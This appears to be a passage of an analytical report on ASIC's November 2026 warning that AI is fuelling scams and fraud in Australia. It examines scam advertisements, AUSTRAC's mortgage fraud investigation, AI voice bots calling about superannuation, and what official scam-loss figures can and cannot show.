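# ASIC's November 2026 warning on AI-fuelled fraud and consumer confidence

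## What ASIC's chair said in November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Sarah Court, chair of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), said in Sydney that AI tools were "supercharging" scams and fraud, and that the loss of trust this might bring "could have a chilling effect". ASIC regulates Australian companies and financial markets, and how banks, insurers, lenders, financial advisers and superannuation (retirement savings) funds treat their customers. In his last speech as chair, *The power of public accountability*, Court's predecessor Longo (2026) said that ASIC began work in 1991 and became responsible for financial consumers in 1998.

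Court spoke at ASIC's annual forum, held over two days at the city's convention centre. ASIC had advertised it around "polycrisis" conditions, meaning several crises that overlap and worsen one another. Her session, the first plenary, was on the state of the economy. She appeared alongside Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia; Danielle Wood, chair of the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy; and Leah Weckert, chief executive of the supermarket group Coles. ASIC (2026) published a transcript. Before Court's turn, Weckert had talked about a suspected cyber attack that Coles had disclosed the day before, Bullock about inflation, and Wood about the growth that AI might bring. The moderator, Amelia Brace, then asked Court whether any particular risk or opportunity most concerned or excited her. Court answered that she was a regulatory lawyer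 and that her mind "probably inevitably turns to risk".

### The reasoning

She began by saying that risks from advances in AI, geopolitical trouble and economic change were converging. She said the regulators she had met abroad shared a sense that "something is coming our way" but did not know how or when. She thought people were underestimating this convergence a little, along with the speed of change.

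Court gave the example of scams, citing a "significant increase in scams and fraud and economic crimes", which she said AI tools were supercharging. She acknowledged that regulators had been talking about scams for decades, but said the technology now allowed misconduct on a larger scale and fakes so good that it had become very difficult to tell whether something was a fraud. She asked whether honest customers could trust a particular transaction if they did not know whom they were dealing with. With enough doubt of that kind, she said, people might lose confidence and trust in the financial system, and "that could have a chilling effect".

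The phrase is familiar from free speech law, where it describes people who hold back from saying lawful things because they fear punishment. In finance, it describes people who avoid honest transactions because they fear fraud. Court did not define it, give a figure for the increase, name a study or propose a new measure. Later in the session, she said that existing laws were broadly sufficient and that customers were coming to accept some delay on payments. This is normal for an unscripted panel answer, but it means the warning is an informed hunch and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

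The only basis Court offered was her long talks with regulators overseas, from which she had just returned. She had not heard them discuss scams and fraud "quite so much" before. She named neither the regulators nor their countries. Her account is decent evidence that worry has spread among regulators, but weaker evidence that fraud itself has grown, because regulators read one another's reports and go to the same meetings, so concern about fraud can spread faster than fraud does.

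### From the transcript to the headline

Three days later, Tchetchenian (2026) wrote in *ASIC says AI-fuelled fraud could have ‘chilling effect’ on consumers*, an article in the mortgage broking publication The Adviser, that Court had warned of a chilling effect "on consumers". In the transcript, her sentence ends at "effect". Adding "on consumers" is a fair reading, since she had just described someone unsure whom they were dealing with. But her words would fit lenders pulling back about as well, because a bank that cannot tell a real loan applicant from an invented one has the same problem.

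Tchetchenian also paired the remark with one from Brendan Thomas, who was not on Court's panel. Thomas is chief executive of AUSTRAC, the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre. According to The Star's *Australia watchdog says money launderers ramping up AI for scams* (2026), AUSTRAC both enforces the rules against money laundering and serves as a financial intelligence unit. Thomas told The Adviser's readers that criminals were using AI to forge documents and create synthetic identities (false people built from invented details or a mix of real and invented ones). He said AUSTRAC had seen this in its work on mortgage fraud, the subject of its *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*. He had made much the same point in May, when Bloomberg Government's *Australia Watchdog Says Money Launderers Ramping Up AI for Scams* (2026) quoted him on AI as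 part of the criminal "money laundering toolkit".

The two officials' remarks, which appear side by side in one article, only partly confirm each other, because fraud is broader than scams. Fraud is obtaining money or some other advantage by deception, whoever the victim is. A scam is a type of fraud in which the criminal deceives the victim into making a payment or handing over information, such as by persuading a retiree to put savings into a fake investment site. Sending a bank forged payslips to get a mortgage is fraud, but no member of the public is deceived. Thomas's mortgage example therefore supports the claim that criminals use AI, but it has little bearing on whether households will grow afraid, because the deceived party is a lender with a fraud department and the likely response is more checking of applicants.

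The difference also determines which cases each agency counts. The National Anti-Scam Centre, a unit of Australia's competition regulator, collects reports of scams and publishes national totals. RegTech Analyst's *ASIC shuts down 12,000 scam sites as AI fuels fraud* (2026) drew on the centre's annual Targeting Scams Report. Those totals would not normally include forged payslips. ASIC takes some of its information from the centre and adds what it learns from licensing financial firms, investigating misconduct and having scam websites removed.

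### A year of warnings

Little of Court's language was new. In January, ASIC published its outlook on the key issues for 2026, which it said aimed to safeguard "trust, integrity and confidence" in the financial system. AAP's *Watchdog pushes financial literacy to counter AI boom* reported ASIC's view in the outlook that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little human input, could exploit people's behavioural biases and amplify the threat of scams. Joe Longo, then chair, called the pace of technological change an "existential risk" for the regulator itself. Business News' *Court to succeed Longo as ASIC chair* (2026) reported in February that Court, his deputy, would replace him on 1 June. ASIC was already using her word "supercharging" before she took over, and it appeared in the headline of FStech's *ASIC warns AI is ‘supercharging’ online scams*.

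In April ASIC (2026) released examples of suspected scam advertising found by its monitoring. One script praised an AI stock-picker named "Deep Blue" that could supposedly predict share prices to the penny with 85% accuracy. The ad used AI as bait and perhaps also as a tool. In May ASIC wrote to licensed financial firms and company directors about cyber attacks. Ell, in *ASIC sounds alarm as AI-driven mortgage fraud accelerates*, reported that ASIC argued in the letter that AI was lowering the barriers for cybercriminals. By August, when Court was chair, ASIC (2026) was describing a sharp rise in scams using deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate real people. It cited the National Anti-Scam Centre's list of the most impersonated public figures, which included the politician Anthony Albanese and the finance journalist Alan Kohler. ASIC's latest warning came after the forum. On 3 December Recamara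 (2026), in *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns*, reported that ASIC had released recordings of automated callers working for lead generators, businesses that find prospective customers for others. These calls are not necessarily scams, but ASIC was worried that AI lets the businesses contact far more people.

An earlier form of the idea of a chill also appears in Longo's May speech to a conference of financial counsellors. He called confidence "the true currency of the financial system", and asked his audience to consider a scam victim who "refuses to transact online" after losing money. Later he said that AI had "turbocharged" online threats. Court connected the two points, which Longo had not done. She also widened the group at issue from scam victims to anyone who can no longer tell a genuine approach from a fake one, which could include people who have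 never lost money. If she is right, the effect could be far larger than a count of victims would suggest, and much harder to observe, because a person who decides against a transaction has nothing to report.

It is less clear how high this worry ranks at ASIC. Later in the session, Brace asked Court which future consumer harm concerned ASIC more than current ones. Court listed firms that neglect the basics while they chase new products, firms that forget that consumer law covers their use of AI, uncertainty over who is liable when one AI agent buys from another, and financial hardship. Scams were not on the list. Recamara (2026), in *ASIC chair puts insurance pricing and claims basics ahead of enforcement priorities*, led his coverage of the forum with her remarks on insurance premiums and claims. In September, Court (2026) discussed consumer confidence in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on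 Corporations and Financial Services, Opening Statement* without mentioning AI or scams. None of ASIC's nine enforcement priorities for 2027 mentions scams or AI-enabled fraud, and the one on AI concerns firms whose own poorly implemented systems harm customers. However, Martin (2026) reported in *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities* that Court stressed that customers responding to a scam are among those who most need to reach a human being.

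These omissions have limited significance because ASIC uses its enforcement priorities to tell licensed firms and company directors what it may take them to court over, and an anonymous scammer overseas is a poor target for a civil penalty. When ASIC set out its corporate plan in August, ASIC (2026) included scams among the areas where harm can spread quickly, and Michael West Media's *Financial watchdog sinks teeth into rapid tech changes* reported that Court regarded the misuse of AI as one of the regulator's main areas of focus.

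### Two claims to test

Court answered that AI increases fraud and that fraud makes people withdraw from honest dealings, though either claim could be true without the other.

"AI increases fraud" can mean that criminals make more attempts because each one costs them less, that a larger share of attempts succeed because the fakes are better, or that each victim loses more. In each case, AI's effect is the difference between actual fraud and the fraud that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If a criminal has a chatbot write an email he would otherwise have written himself, the count of AI-assisted frauds rises but the amount of fraud doesn't. Losses could also fall while AI made every scam more persuasive, if banks got better at stopping payments over the same period. So neither a collection of AI cases nor a rising total is enough on its own to show whether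 AI has increased fraud.

The claim about withdrawal is harder to establish, partly because ASIC wants some withdrawal. It tells people to be especially cautious about celebrity endorsements, and Court ended the session hoping the public could be "sceptical as needed". Someone who hangs up on an automated caller offering a superannuation check is probably better off. A survey in which people report less trust may reflect this sensible caution rather than a chilling effect, in which people reject honest offers as well as fake ones.

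The victim Longo described avoids one channel but may still use a branch or the telephone, which takes more time, and the bank may keep the customer. Avoiding investment or advice altogether could cost a household much more over the years, though many people were already reluctant to invest or seek advice. In a later session at the forum, the consumer advocate Xavier O'Halloran described research, done a few years earlier with a focus on people over 45, in which about 37% did not trust financial advisers and did not want advice. Another panellist, Daniel Shrimski, said that Australians kept 24% of their financial assets in cash, which he thought far too much. Neither man blamed scams or AI. Any reluctance caused by AI-fuelled scams would add to this older reluctance and be easy to confuse with it.

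Court spoke of confidence "in the system", meaning the financial system, and did not predict that Australians would spend less overall. Economists use "consumer confidence" more broadly, for how households feel about their finances and the economy, usually as a survey index. Australians had reasons besides scams to spend less. Bullock told the same panel that the Reserve Bank had raised interest rates five times since the start of the year, by 1.25 percentage points in all, with oil prices high and the housing market falling. Weckert said that shoppers were trading steak for mince. If a sentiment index dropped at the end of 2026, it would be very hard to work out how much of the drop, if any, was due to scams.

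## Documented cases of AI in fraud against Australians and their lenders

If AI is increasing fraud, investigators should be able to identify frauds in which criminals used it, and in Australia they can. ASIC has published investment scam advertisements that it suspects scammers made with AI. AUSTRAC says a mortgage fraud investigation covering ten banks uncovered the use of AI. The recorded AI calls about superannuation are a third example, though they may not be fraud. In each case, it is fairly clear that someone used AI, or probably did, but much less clear how much of the harm AI caused.

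### From the advertisement to the payment

Investment scams often reach victims through social media advertisements. In April, ASIC published two that it had found through its monitoring. In one, the speaker says they thought it was all a scam until they saw an AI program that "trades the markets automatically". The speaker claims that the program needs no coding and makes money while its owner sleeps. They also say that 19-year-olds are becoming millionaires with it while the viewer waits for Friday's pay, and that the viewer only has to click a button.

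The other advertisement is for "Deep Blue", a supposed AI stock-picker. In the script, the founder loses his life savings to a fraudulent broker, then spends three years recruiting former analysts from JP Morgan, Citadel and Renaissance Technologies, a bank and two investment firms famous for their trading. A staff member called Sarah puts in $500 on a Monday and has $1,247 by Thursday, a gain of about 150%. She has no idea which shares she owns, which the script presents as a selling point.

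Both scripts open with the fear of scams. One speaker had that fear and got over it, and the founder of Deep Blue is presented as a victim who decided to fight back. Whoever wrote the scripts expected a wary audience and thought wariness would help the sale. This complicates Court's warning a little, because some people who become suspicious of finance may fall for a more sympathetic scammer instead of staying away. But two advertisements that ASIC chose to publish are thin evidence for that. Nobody has shown that anyone fell for them, and ASIC said it knew of no loss tied to either one.

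A click may lead to a fake news page. ASIC warned that these pages carry AI-generated endorsements from celebrities and prominent Australians, so the victim seems to be reading about a familiar person's investment success. *How AI deepfakes of brawling politicians are being used* (2026), an item from the Brisbane radio station 4BC, described a cryptocurrency scam that targeted people's superannuation and bank details with deepfakes of Australian politicians fighting. The station's guest was a technology expert, so this is weaker evidence than a regulator's finding or a police case.

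Social media platforms can stop the scam earliest, before anyone sees the advertisement. Alan Kirkland, an ASIC commissioner, told the November forum that platforms should look for these advertisements themselves, remove the ones ASIC reports and stop taking money from obvious scammers. The Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law, will put new obligations on platforms from March 2027.

Platforms miss some of the advertisements because of cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. According to ASIC, what people see can depend on their device or location. A platform's reviewer might see a harmless page about household budgeting, while someone on a phone in Brisbane sees the fake news report. A moderator following up a complaint may also see the harmless version. Some advertisements run only briefly and then return with a new look. ASIC therefore uses an outside company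 to watch for them around the clock, confirm that they are malicious and work out who can take them offline. Cloaking is older than generative AI and doesn't depend on it, but it helps AI-made fakes get past checks that might otherwise have caught them.

Kirkland said the advertisements aim to get people to hand over their details. A salesperson can then ring and steer the victim to a trading platform, a website controlled by the scammers with a login and a fake balance that seems to grow. Some operators claim that ASIC has "certified and licensed" them, or show a registration certificate with another company's number on it. Anyone can check these claims by looking up the licence or company number on ASIC's website, though ASIC warns that even a genuine registration is not an endorsement.

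Scammers may also be using AI in the follow-up calls. Finance Magnates, a news site for the trading industry, reported that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, warned in late 2025 that criminals posing as brokers were using deepfake video and cloned voices in live video calls. The Australian examples ASIC published in April were advertisements, and it released no recording of a scam call with them.

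The payment is the last chance to prevent the loss, and the victim's bank is often best placed to stop it. In ASIC's transcript of the forum, Paul O'Malley, chair of the Commonwealth Bank (CBA), said his bank processes 25 million payments a day and blocks 52,000 for suspected fraud, or about one in 480. Money that leaves by other routes is harder to catch. Thomas, AUSTRAC's chief executive, told the forum that scammers were targeting older Australians with cryptocurrency investments, and that his agency was focusing on machines that turn cash into digital currency. He said millions of dollars had moved from superannuation into cryptocurrency schemes.

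Six days after Court's remark, ASIC warned in its *Alert* (2026) of scammers who pose as its staff and offer, for a payment, to recover money lost to an earlier scam. Some of their emails carried a real employee's name and email footer, which can be copied without AI. This impersonation may do more harm to trust than a fake politician does, because the target believes the regulator is trying to help.

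### Using AI and selling it

ASIC's April warning was about "AI-powered" investment scams, which can mean scams made with AI or scams that promise profits from AI. A scam can be one without being the other. For example, a deepfake of a politician could promote a gold mine, and anyone with a camera could have recorded the speech about Friday's pay without AI.

The promise of AI trading is easy to document because it appears in the scammers' script. ASIC considers it very unlikely that the trading bots exist, so in some of these scams AI may be only a marketing claim. Finance Magnates reported that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, had flagged at least 20 nearly identical websites that advertised AI-based trading and had no verifiable operator. The similarity suggests that the sites were built from a template, a method criminals used long before chatbots.

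Establishing that a scammer used AI is harder. ASIC called the two videos "suspected" examples and did not explain how it judged them. The suspicion is plausible, but a polished video alone is weak evidence of AI use.

Whether AI is mainly bait or mainly a tool affects how well the cases support Court's first claim. If AI is mainly bait, a scammer who now sells an imaginary trading bot might otherwise have sold imaginary cryptocurrency, and total fraud would be much the same. If AI is mainly a tool, it could let the same gang run more scams, or better ones, on any subject. The advertisements ASIC cites may well use AI in both ways, so they are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations.

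### The mortgage investigation

The lending case began at CBA, Australia's largest lender. In February the Australian Financial Review reported that the bank had uncovered a cluster of loans that borrowers had obtained with false documents, including income statements made with the help of AI. *CBA refers brokers, accountants to police over massive loan fraud* (2026), which the newspaper published in March, reported that CBA had referred two mortgage brokers and several accountants to police and that the suspect lending could reach $1 billion. The applications also involved draft tax returns and shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no real business.

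CBA shared its findings through the Fintel Alliance, a partnership in which AUSTRAC, banks and law enforcement pool intelligence. Thomas told non-bank lenders in *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit* that the alliance then tested the findings on nine of the other largest lenders and found signs of wider exposure. The project, Operation Claw, also involved the tax office, the New South Wales police and crime commission, the national criminal intelligence commission, ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks.

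AUSTRAC reported in August that suspect loan applications contained inflated incomes, misrepresented employment, and fabricated or unverifiable business activity. These applications could look ordinary to a lender because they came through a familiar broker, with documents that matched the customer's stated income and work. Sometimes money from overseas or third parties completed the purchase and then covered the repayments, which would have kept the loan looking healthy.

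One of the main giveaways was that the same brokers, accountants and law firms kept appearing across applications, and the same warning signs turned up at bank after bank. "Each bank may see only one fragment," Thomas said. Analysts looking for these patterns care more about who sent the documents than how convincing they are, so better forgeries would not have done much to hide the fraud from them. Better forgeries would help more at the start, when a loan officer is deciding whether to accept a single payslip.

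AUSTRAC put the suspect lending at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars across the ten banks, mostly for property in Sydney. That is less than the $1 billion the newspaper had reported as possible at CBA alone. The two figures probably measure different things, because the newspaper's was an upper limit for one bank and AUSTRAC's covers the lending that the joint analysis flagged. Both figures measure lending rather than losses. A borrower who lied about his income may be meeting his repayments on a house worth more than the loan. The bank has then taken on a risk it never agreed to but has not yet lost money, though the falling housing market that Bullock described could lead to losses.

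AUSTRAC gave law enforcement, ASIC, the tax office and the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, the names of people and firms that might be involved. It did not say how many, but MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported hundreds of brokers, lawyers, accountants and high-risk companies. AUSTRAC said it had supplied the names "for intelligence purposes", so the referrals are leads that might never result in charges. Banks had ended some of the relationships involved.

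AUSTRAC announced no charges in August, but police had charged a broker and a former banker over an alleged multimillion-dollar fraud syndicate. *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe* (Tchetchenian, 2026) cited that case among continuing police investigations. In September, *Is mortgage fraud still a threat in Australia's lending landscape?* (Ell, 2026) said recent arrests had drawn attention back to mortgage fraud. It is not clear whether Operation Claw led to any of those arrests.

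Thomas told the non-bank lenders that the alliance was seeing "recurring patterns of behaviour" rather than a single scheme or network. Early signs suggested that people were mostly lying to get credit, with no consistent pattern of organised crime. AUSTRAC later said it had found no evidence of widespread money laundering.

### How much of it involved AI

AUSTRAC did not mention AI in its August announcement. In his speech to the non-bank lenders, Thomas had said that AI tools could now produce a full set of papers for a person within minutes, including passports, payslips, bank statements and an employment history, and that criminals could add deepfake audio or video to pass remote identity checks. But he was describing general trends. He did not mention AI when he discussed the mortgage case, where he talked about false information, weak verification and referral channels that lenders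 had trusted for years.

Thomas made the connection on 18 November, the second day of ASIC's forum, in a session called "Meet the regulators" with Court and the heads of APRA and the competition regulator. The moderator asked whether AI agents were the threat to focus on. Thomas answered that AUSTRAC had assessed their use in money laundering and was not yet seeing significant reports of it in Australia. He then made his remark about synthetic identities and forged documents, and said AUSTRAC "certainly saw it" in its mortgage fraud work. He added that some of AUSTRAC's European counterparts were seeing a great deal of it in banking.

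Thomas is well placed to know, and he is more believable about this AI threat because he had just played down another. But he did not say how many loans or documents were involved, or how his agency could tell that AI had made the documents. Tchetchenian wrote in November that AUSTRAC had confirmed AI was being "widely used" to exploit mortgage lending, which is a stronger claim than anything Thomas said about Australia. AUSTRAC's published findings also fit forged documents better than synthetic identities, because they describe false incomes and jobs but no borrower who turned out not to exist.

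*Mortgage fraud*, by MinterEllison lawyers Rigby and Shackell (2026), lists AI-generated documents as one influence on rising mortgage fraud, along with broker misconduct and the risk of malicious insiders. That seems about right, because the quality of a payslip hardly matters if a bank employee is willing to approve the application without checking it, or if the bank trusts the broker's word. AI probably helped with some of the paperwork in an unknown share of the loans, but the published evidence points to a larger role for dishonest or careless professionals and for lenders that did not check them closely enough.

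Lenders could stop much of this fraud by getting income figures directly from the tax office, which would make a convincing fake payslip much less useful. Thomas said in August that the best time to act is before approval, because money is much harder to recover once it has moved. Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026) reported that two banking associations wanted lenders to have access to verified tax office data through the Consumer Data Right, Australia's data-sharing scheme.

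Thomas also described crime groups that specialise in one activity and sell it to others. Sellers on the dark web were offering to design scam bots for buyers. He said this trade was growing in the region and that Australia was seeing some take-up. If he is right, a gang no longer needs its own technical skill to use AI. Thomas will soon deal with such cases at ASIC. Martin (2026), in *AUSTRAC chief Brendan Thomas named ASIC deputy chair from January*, reported that he starts there on 27 January 2027.

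### The voice bots calling about superannuation

The automated calls that ASIC made public on 1 December are a borderline case of fraud. The bot offers a free check on how a person's superannuation is performing. Australian Broker's *ASIC warns licensees over AI-powered lead generation* (2026) described a recording in which it asks whether the person's balance is above $70,000. It also collects their age, location, employment and current fund, then arranges for a consultant to contact them. The bot doesn't disclose that it is AI unless the person asks directly.

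To the person who answers, the call resembles the opening of an investment scam. A stranger makes a friendly offer, gathers some details and sets up another call. The difference is that the consultant may later pass the customer to a licensed financial adviser, who recommends switching to a real fund. The adviser owes the client legal duties, but the client can still end up much worse off and may never learn that a lead generator chose to pursue them because of their balance.

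Australia restricts hawking, which FinanceFeeds' *ASIC warns of cold callers advising investors into high-risk investments* defined as unsolicited marketing and sales of financial products. ASIC's past cases against cold-calling businesses included criminal convictions for hawking. A bot that offers only a free review could fall outside that definition, since it is not selling a product itself. ASIC says licensed firms must meet their obligations whether their lead generator uses people or AI. In February, ASIC (2026) published a list of 44 entities involved in the trade but warned that being listed did not imply a breach of the law. ASIC (2026) later added another 19.

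Cold calling did a lot of harm before the callers used bots. Mondaq's *ASIC issues warning over dodgy cold calling operators and online baiting tactics* described callers who got people's details from data brokers or click-bait advertisements and supplied leads to advisers, some of whom then recommended high-risk property schemes. ASIC's earlier review, *Exposing high-pressure cold calling tactics and social media click-bait*, found that cold calling had led people to move considerable amounts of superannuation and that the operators had received significant payments. In November, Kirkland discussed on radio an investigation into unlicensed telemarketers whose advertisements and pushy selling had led Australians to move $678 million into high-risk schemes. 4BC headlined the item *ASIC sounds urgent alarm over $678M Superannuation scam bleeding Aussie nest eggs* (2026). Under the definition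 used here, a hard sell into a real but risky product is a scam only if the seller deceives the customer, and the headline is not enough to establish that.

AI's role is clearer in these calls than in the mortgage case, because the bot is the caller and ASIC has the recordings. But Kirkland was describing a risk when he said that many more Australians "could be exposed" to such calls. The recordings cannot show how many calls the bots have made or how many people changed funds afterwards.

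Licensed firms could interrupt the process by supervising whoever finds their customers. ASIC's November review of 15 licensees suggests that some don't. According to Australian Broker, some had let unqualified or unlicensed outsiders assess clients' attitudes to risk and discuss recommendations with them. People who receive a call can hang up and ring their fund on a number they already have. If enough people hang up on every caller, honest funds and advisers will find it harder to reach anyone. That would be the kind of chilling effect Court described, and it could happen even if all the bots' calls were legal.

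### What a case can establish

A well-documented case shows that a method is in use but not how common it is, because these cases are not a random sample. ASIC publishes examples to warn the public and has good reason to pick vivid ones, and the Fintel Alliance looked for mortgage fraud after CBA had already found some. The best fakes may never be detected, which would make AI use look rarer than it is. Officials and victims who expect AI may also mistake polished videos for AI-generated ones, which would make it look more common than it is.

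It is just as hard to tell whether a fraud needed AI. Thomas told the forum about an overseas crime group that broke into a superannuation fund member's computer and found their account details. The group followed the member on social media until the member went abroad, then impersonated them and asked the fund to release money. The attempt failed because the member noticed it and the bank had frozen the transaction. Thomas did not mention AI. The group got as far as requesting a payment by hacking a computer and waiting for the member to travel, and a cloned voice might have helped them or made no difference.

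Comparing frauds that used AI with frauds that didn't may not solve this problem. Finance Magnates reported that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, found in January 2026 that AI-enabled operations took 4.5 times more money per victim than traditional methods. But large, well-organised gangs are probably the quickest to adopt AI, and they may already have been taking more from each victim. To find out how much AI itself adds, researchers would have to try the same deception on similar people with and without it.

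## Official figures on losses, reports and takedowns

If AI is supercharging fraud, Australians should be losing more money than they did before criminals had it. They reported losing $2.18 billion to scams in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which was 7.8% more than in 2024. Investment scams took $837.7 million of that, more than any other type. But losses were higher in 2022 and 2023:

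| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.8 billion |
| 2022 | $3.1 billion |
| 2023 | $2.7 billion |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion |

### The 2022 peak

The largest rise in the table came before most criminals could have used a chatbot, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses then fell for two years while AI tools became much better and cheaper. Even after losses rose in 2025, the total was 29.7% below the peak, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*.

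Some of the jump in 2022 may come from changes since 2021 in which organisations supply the figures. For 2021, Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, gives almost $1.8 billion in reported losses and a headline figure of more than $2 billion, which includes an estimate of unreported losses. Only the lower figure is comparable with the $2.18 billion for 2025.

The peak rules out the simplest version of Court's first claim, that AI has pushed reported losses to new heights. AI might still have kept losses from falling further, or it might have begun to raise them only in 2025, as deepfakes improved. Catriona Lowe, deputy chair of the competition regulator, which runs the centre, blamed both AI and scam compounds, the large sites where criminal syndicates run scams. If the 2025 increase is the start of an AI effect, that should show in which kinds of scam grew and how much each victim lost.

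### How the centre builds the total

Five bodies supply the figures. Scamwatch takes reports from the public, and ReportCyber takes reports of cybercrime for the police. The Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, a company formed by the major banks, pools its members' records. IDCARE, a charity, helps people whose identity or money has been stolen. ASIC adds the reports it receives, including some from overseas regulators. The centre adds these together and subtracts the duplicates it can identify, which came to $438.1 million in losses and 30,125 reports in 2025.

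The centre looks for duplicates between Scamwatch and ReportCyber by matching names and losses. It removes IDCARE cases that another contributor had referred to the charity. The banks supply records without names, which makes them harder to match. Someone who loses $80,000 and tells both the bank and the police may therefore add $160,000 to the total, and the centre says some overlap is likely. The banks' figures also do not account for money that customers later get back.

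Unreported losses, by contrast, lower the total. The centre cites an official estimate that almost 30% of people who experienced a scam did not report it, but it thinks many of them lost little or nothing.

Some of these flaws changed in 2025, which makes it harder to compare that year's figures with earlier ones. Losses reported to ASIC rose by $41.6 million, equal to about a quarter of the national increase. The centre suggested that the rise might be due to a simpler online form and to one case in which many overseas victims reported the same entity. The banks' exchange also stopped disclosing which members contribute, so a rise in its figures could be due to more scams or to more banks contributing data.

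This makes it hard to say how many more people lost money. The centre counted 274,577 reports with a loss, up 11.2%. That count adds the figures from Scamwatch, ReportCyber, the banks and IDCARE without removing duplicates. The same sum for 2024, however, gives a rise of about 17%, roughly nine-tenths of it from the banks. Dividing the four bodies' losses by their loss reports gives an average of about $9,100 in 2025, down from about $10,100. Cheap, automated scams that take less from more victims could explain this, but so could the addition of a few banks with many small cases.

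### Which scams grew

Losses to investment scams, which account for most of the AI-made advertisements and fake endorsements ASIC has found, fell by 11.4% in 2025. Losses to romance scams fell by 10.8%, and losses to remote access scams, in which the scammer takes control of the victim's computer, fell by about a third. But losses to phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords and other details, rose by 15.5% to $97.6 million, and losses to scams that redirect a payment to the wrong account rose by 9.3% to $166.8 million.

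Losses in "other", the category for everything outside the five costliest scam types, rose by almost half, from $582.3 million to $872.1 million, which is more than the entire national increase. Just over half of that money appears in the banks' records. Job scams are probably part of the growth, since losses to them on Scamwatch rose from $13.7 million to $24.8 million. Banks may also have labelled cases differently. Scammers could have used AI in any of these scams, but fake celebrities selling investments did not drive the 2025 increase.

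Scamwatch accounts for about an eighth of the losses but provides most of the detail. Its median loss fell from $500 to $400, which the centre took as a sign that criminals were succeeding with more people but taking less from each. The median mostly reflects shopping scams, which made up 12,248 of Scamwatch's 28,202 loss reports and had an average loss of under $900. A few hundred more reports of people losing their life savings to deepfake scams would barely change it.

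Losses reported to Scamwatch from scams that began online rose by 21.8% to $158.5 million, while losses from scams that began with a phone call fell by about a third to $72.5 million. Voice-cloning scams should cause most of their losses over the phone, so the fall suggests that they were not yet a major source of losses in 2025, or that call blocking more than offset them. Email scams drew the most reports, 84,861, but only about 5% of the people who reported them lost money.

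Australians aged 65 and over still lose the most, accounting for 26.5% of Scamwatch losses though they make up about 17% of the population. But their losses fell by 10.9% in 2025, to $88.8 million, while losses rose in every age group under 55. Their investment scam losses fell by 23.8%, after a 20.4% drop the year before. Older people's losses would probably have risen if AI worked mainly by fooling people who don't know what it can do, although the fall may also reflect the many warnings that the centre and others have aimed at them.

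### The first half of 2026

The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* reported that losses reported to Scamwatch from January to March this year were $76.7 million, 17% lower than a year earlier, and that the number of reports fell by a similar percentage. Losses reported to the police also fell, and the centre understood that banks were seeing a similar decline. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from one quarter.

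By the middle of the year, most of the improvement had disappeared. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* put losses reported to Scamwatch and ReportCyber at $554.1 million for the first half of the year, up 1%. The number of reports fell by 11% compared with the first half of 2025, according to Switzer. These totals exclude data from banks, so they are not equivalent to half of an annual figure.

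Scamwatch's share of the losses was $156.6 million, about 10% less than the $173.8 million the National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) gave for the first half of 2025 after correcting an error. Losses reported to ReportCyber must therefore have risen. Money magazine's *Why smart people still fall for scams* (2026) gave $210 million for the same period, which would make the fall about 25%, but the centre's own figure is safer to use.

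Information Age suggested that people were avoiding simple scams and losing more to elaborate ones, many of them made with generative AI. That may be right, but the average loss per report also rises when people stop reporting scams that cost them nothing. Something like this happened in 2025, when Scamwatch's reports of scam texts fell from 77,365 to 29,058. This drop was nearly as large as the total fall in Scamwatch reports, and it doesn't show how persuasive the remaining scams were.

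### Losses in Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore's scam losses have also been falling. Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reported that they fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, from more than S$500 million in the first half of 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) described this as the continuation of a downward trend. Criminals who target Singapore can use the same AI tools, so if the tools are increasing fraud there, something else is more than offsetting the increase. The trend is more useful than the amount for comparison with Australia, because Singapore's figures come from its police, while Australia's also draw on banks, a charity and a financial regulator.

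Foreign loss totals can be misleading. In New Zealand, the online safety charity Netsafe and its partner, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, estimated losses of NZ$503.5 million over the past year, about a sixth of their previous estimate of NZ$3 billion. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) explained that the alliance had changed its method and that the new estimate relied on 90 survey answers. The share of adults who had encountered a scam hardly changed. Comparing Australia's reported losses with the older estimate would have made it seem that New Zealand, a much smaller country, was losing more.

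### Attempts that never become losses

A defender of Court's claim could answer that attempts have risen but better defences are stopping more of them. If AI doubled the number of attempts, but banks and phone companies stopped two-thirds of those that would once have succeeded, losses would still fall by a third.

In Broker Daily's *AI supercharges Australia's scam problem* (2026), ANZ said its scam losses had fallen by 24% despite "increased scam activity", but it gave no count of attempts, so the size of that increase is unknown. National Australia Bank estimated that losses to investment scams involving superannuation were 389% higher between October 2025 and July 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of cases stayed about the same. More persuasive scams might explain the higher average loss, but so might a handful of very large losses, and the estimate covers only one bank and one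 narrow type of scam.

Phone companies count some failed scam attempts. They told the communications regulator that they blocked 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025. They have blocked almost a billion scam texts since the rules began to cover them. The first full year was 2023, so the average must be well above 200 million a year, which makes the 2025 figure for texts low. Scammers may be sending fewer texts or getting more past the filters, or they may have moved to social media, where phone companies can't see them.

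Hidden scam attempts could explain why losses are falling despite scammers' use of AI, but these counts don't show that attempts have risen. That explanation also depends on how well the defences work. A blocked text affects public confidence much less than one that arrives, even if the recipient deletes it.

### What the takedowns count

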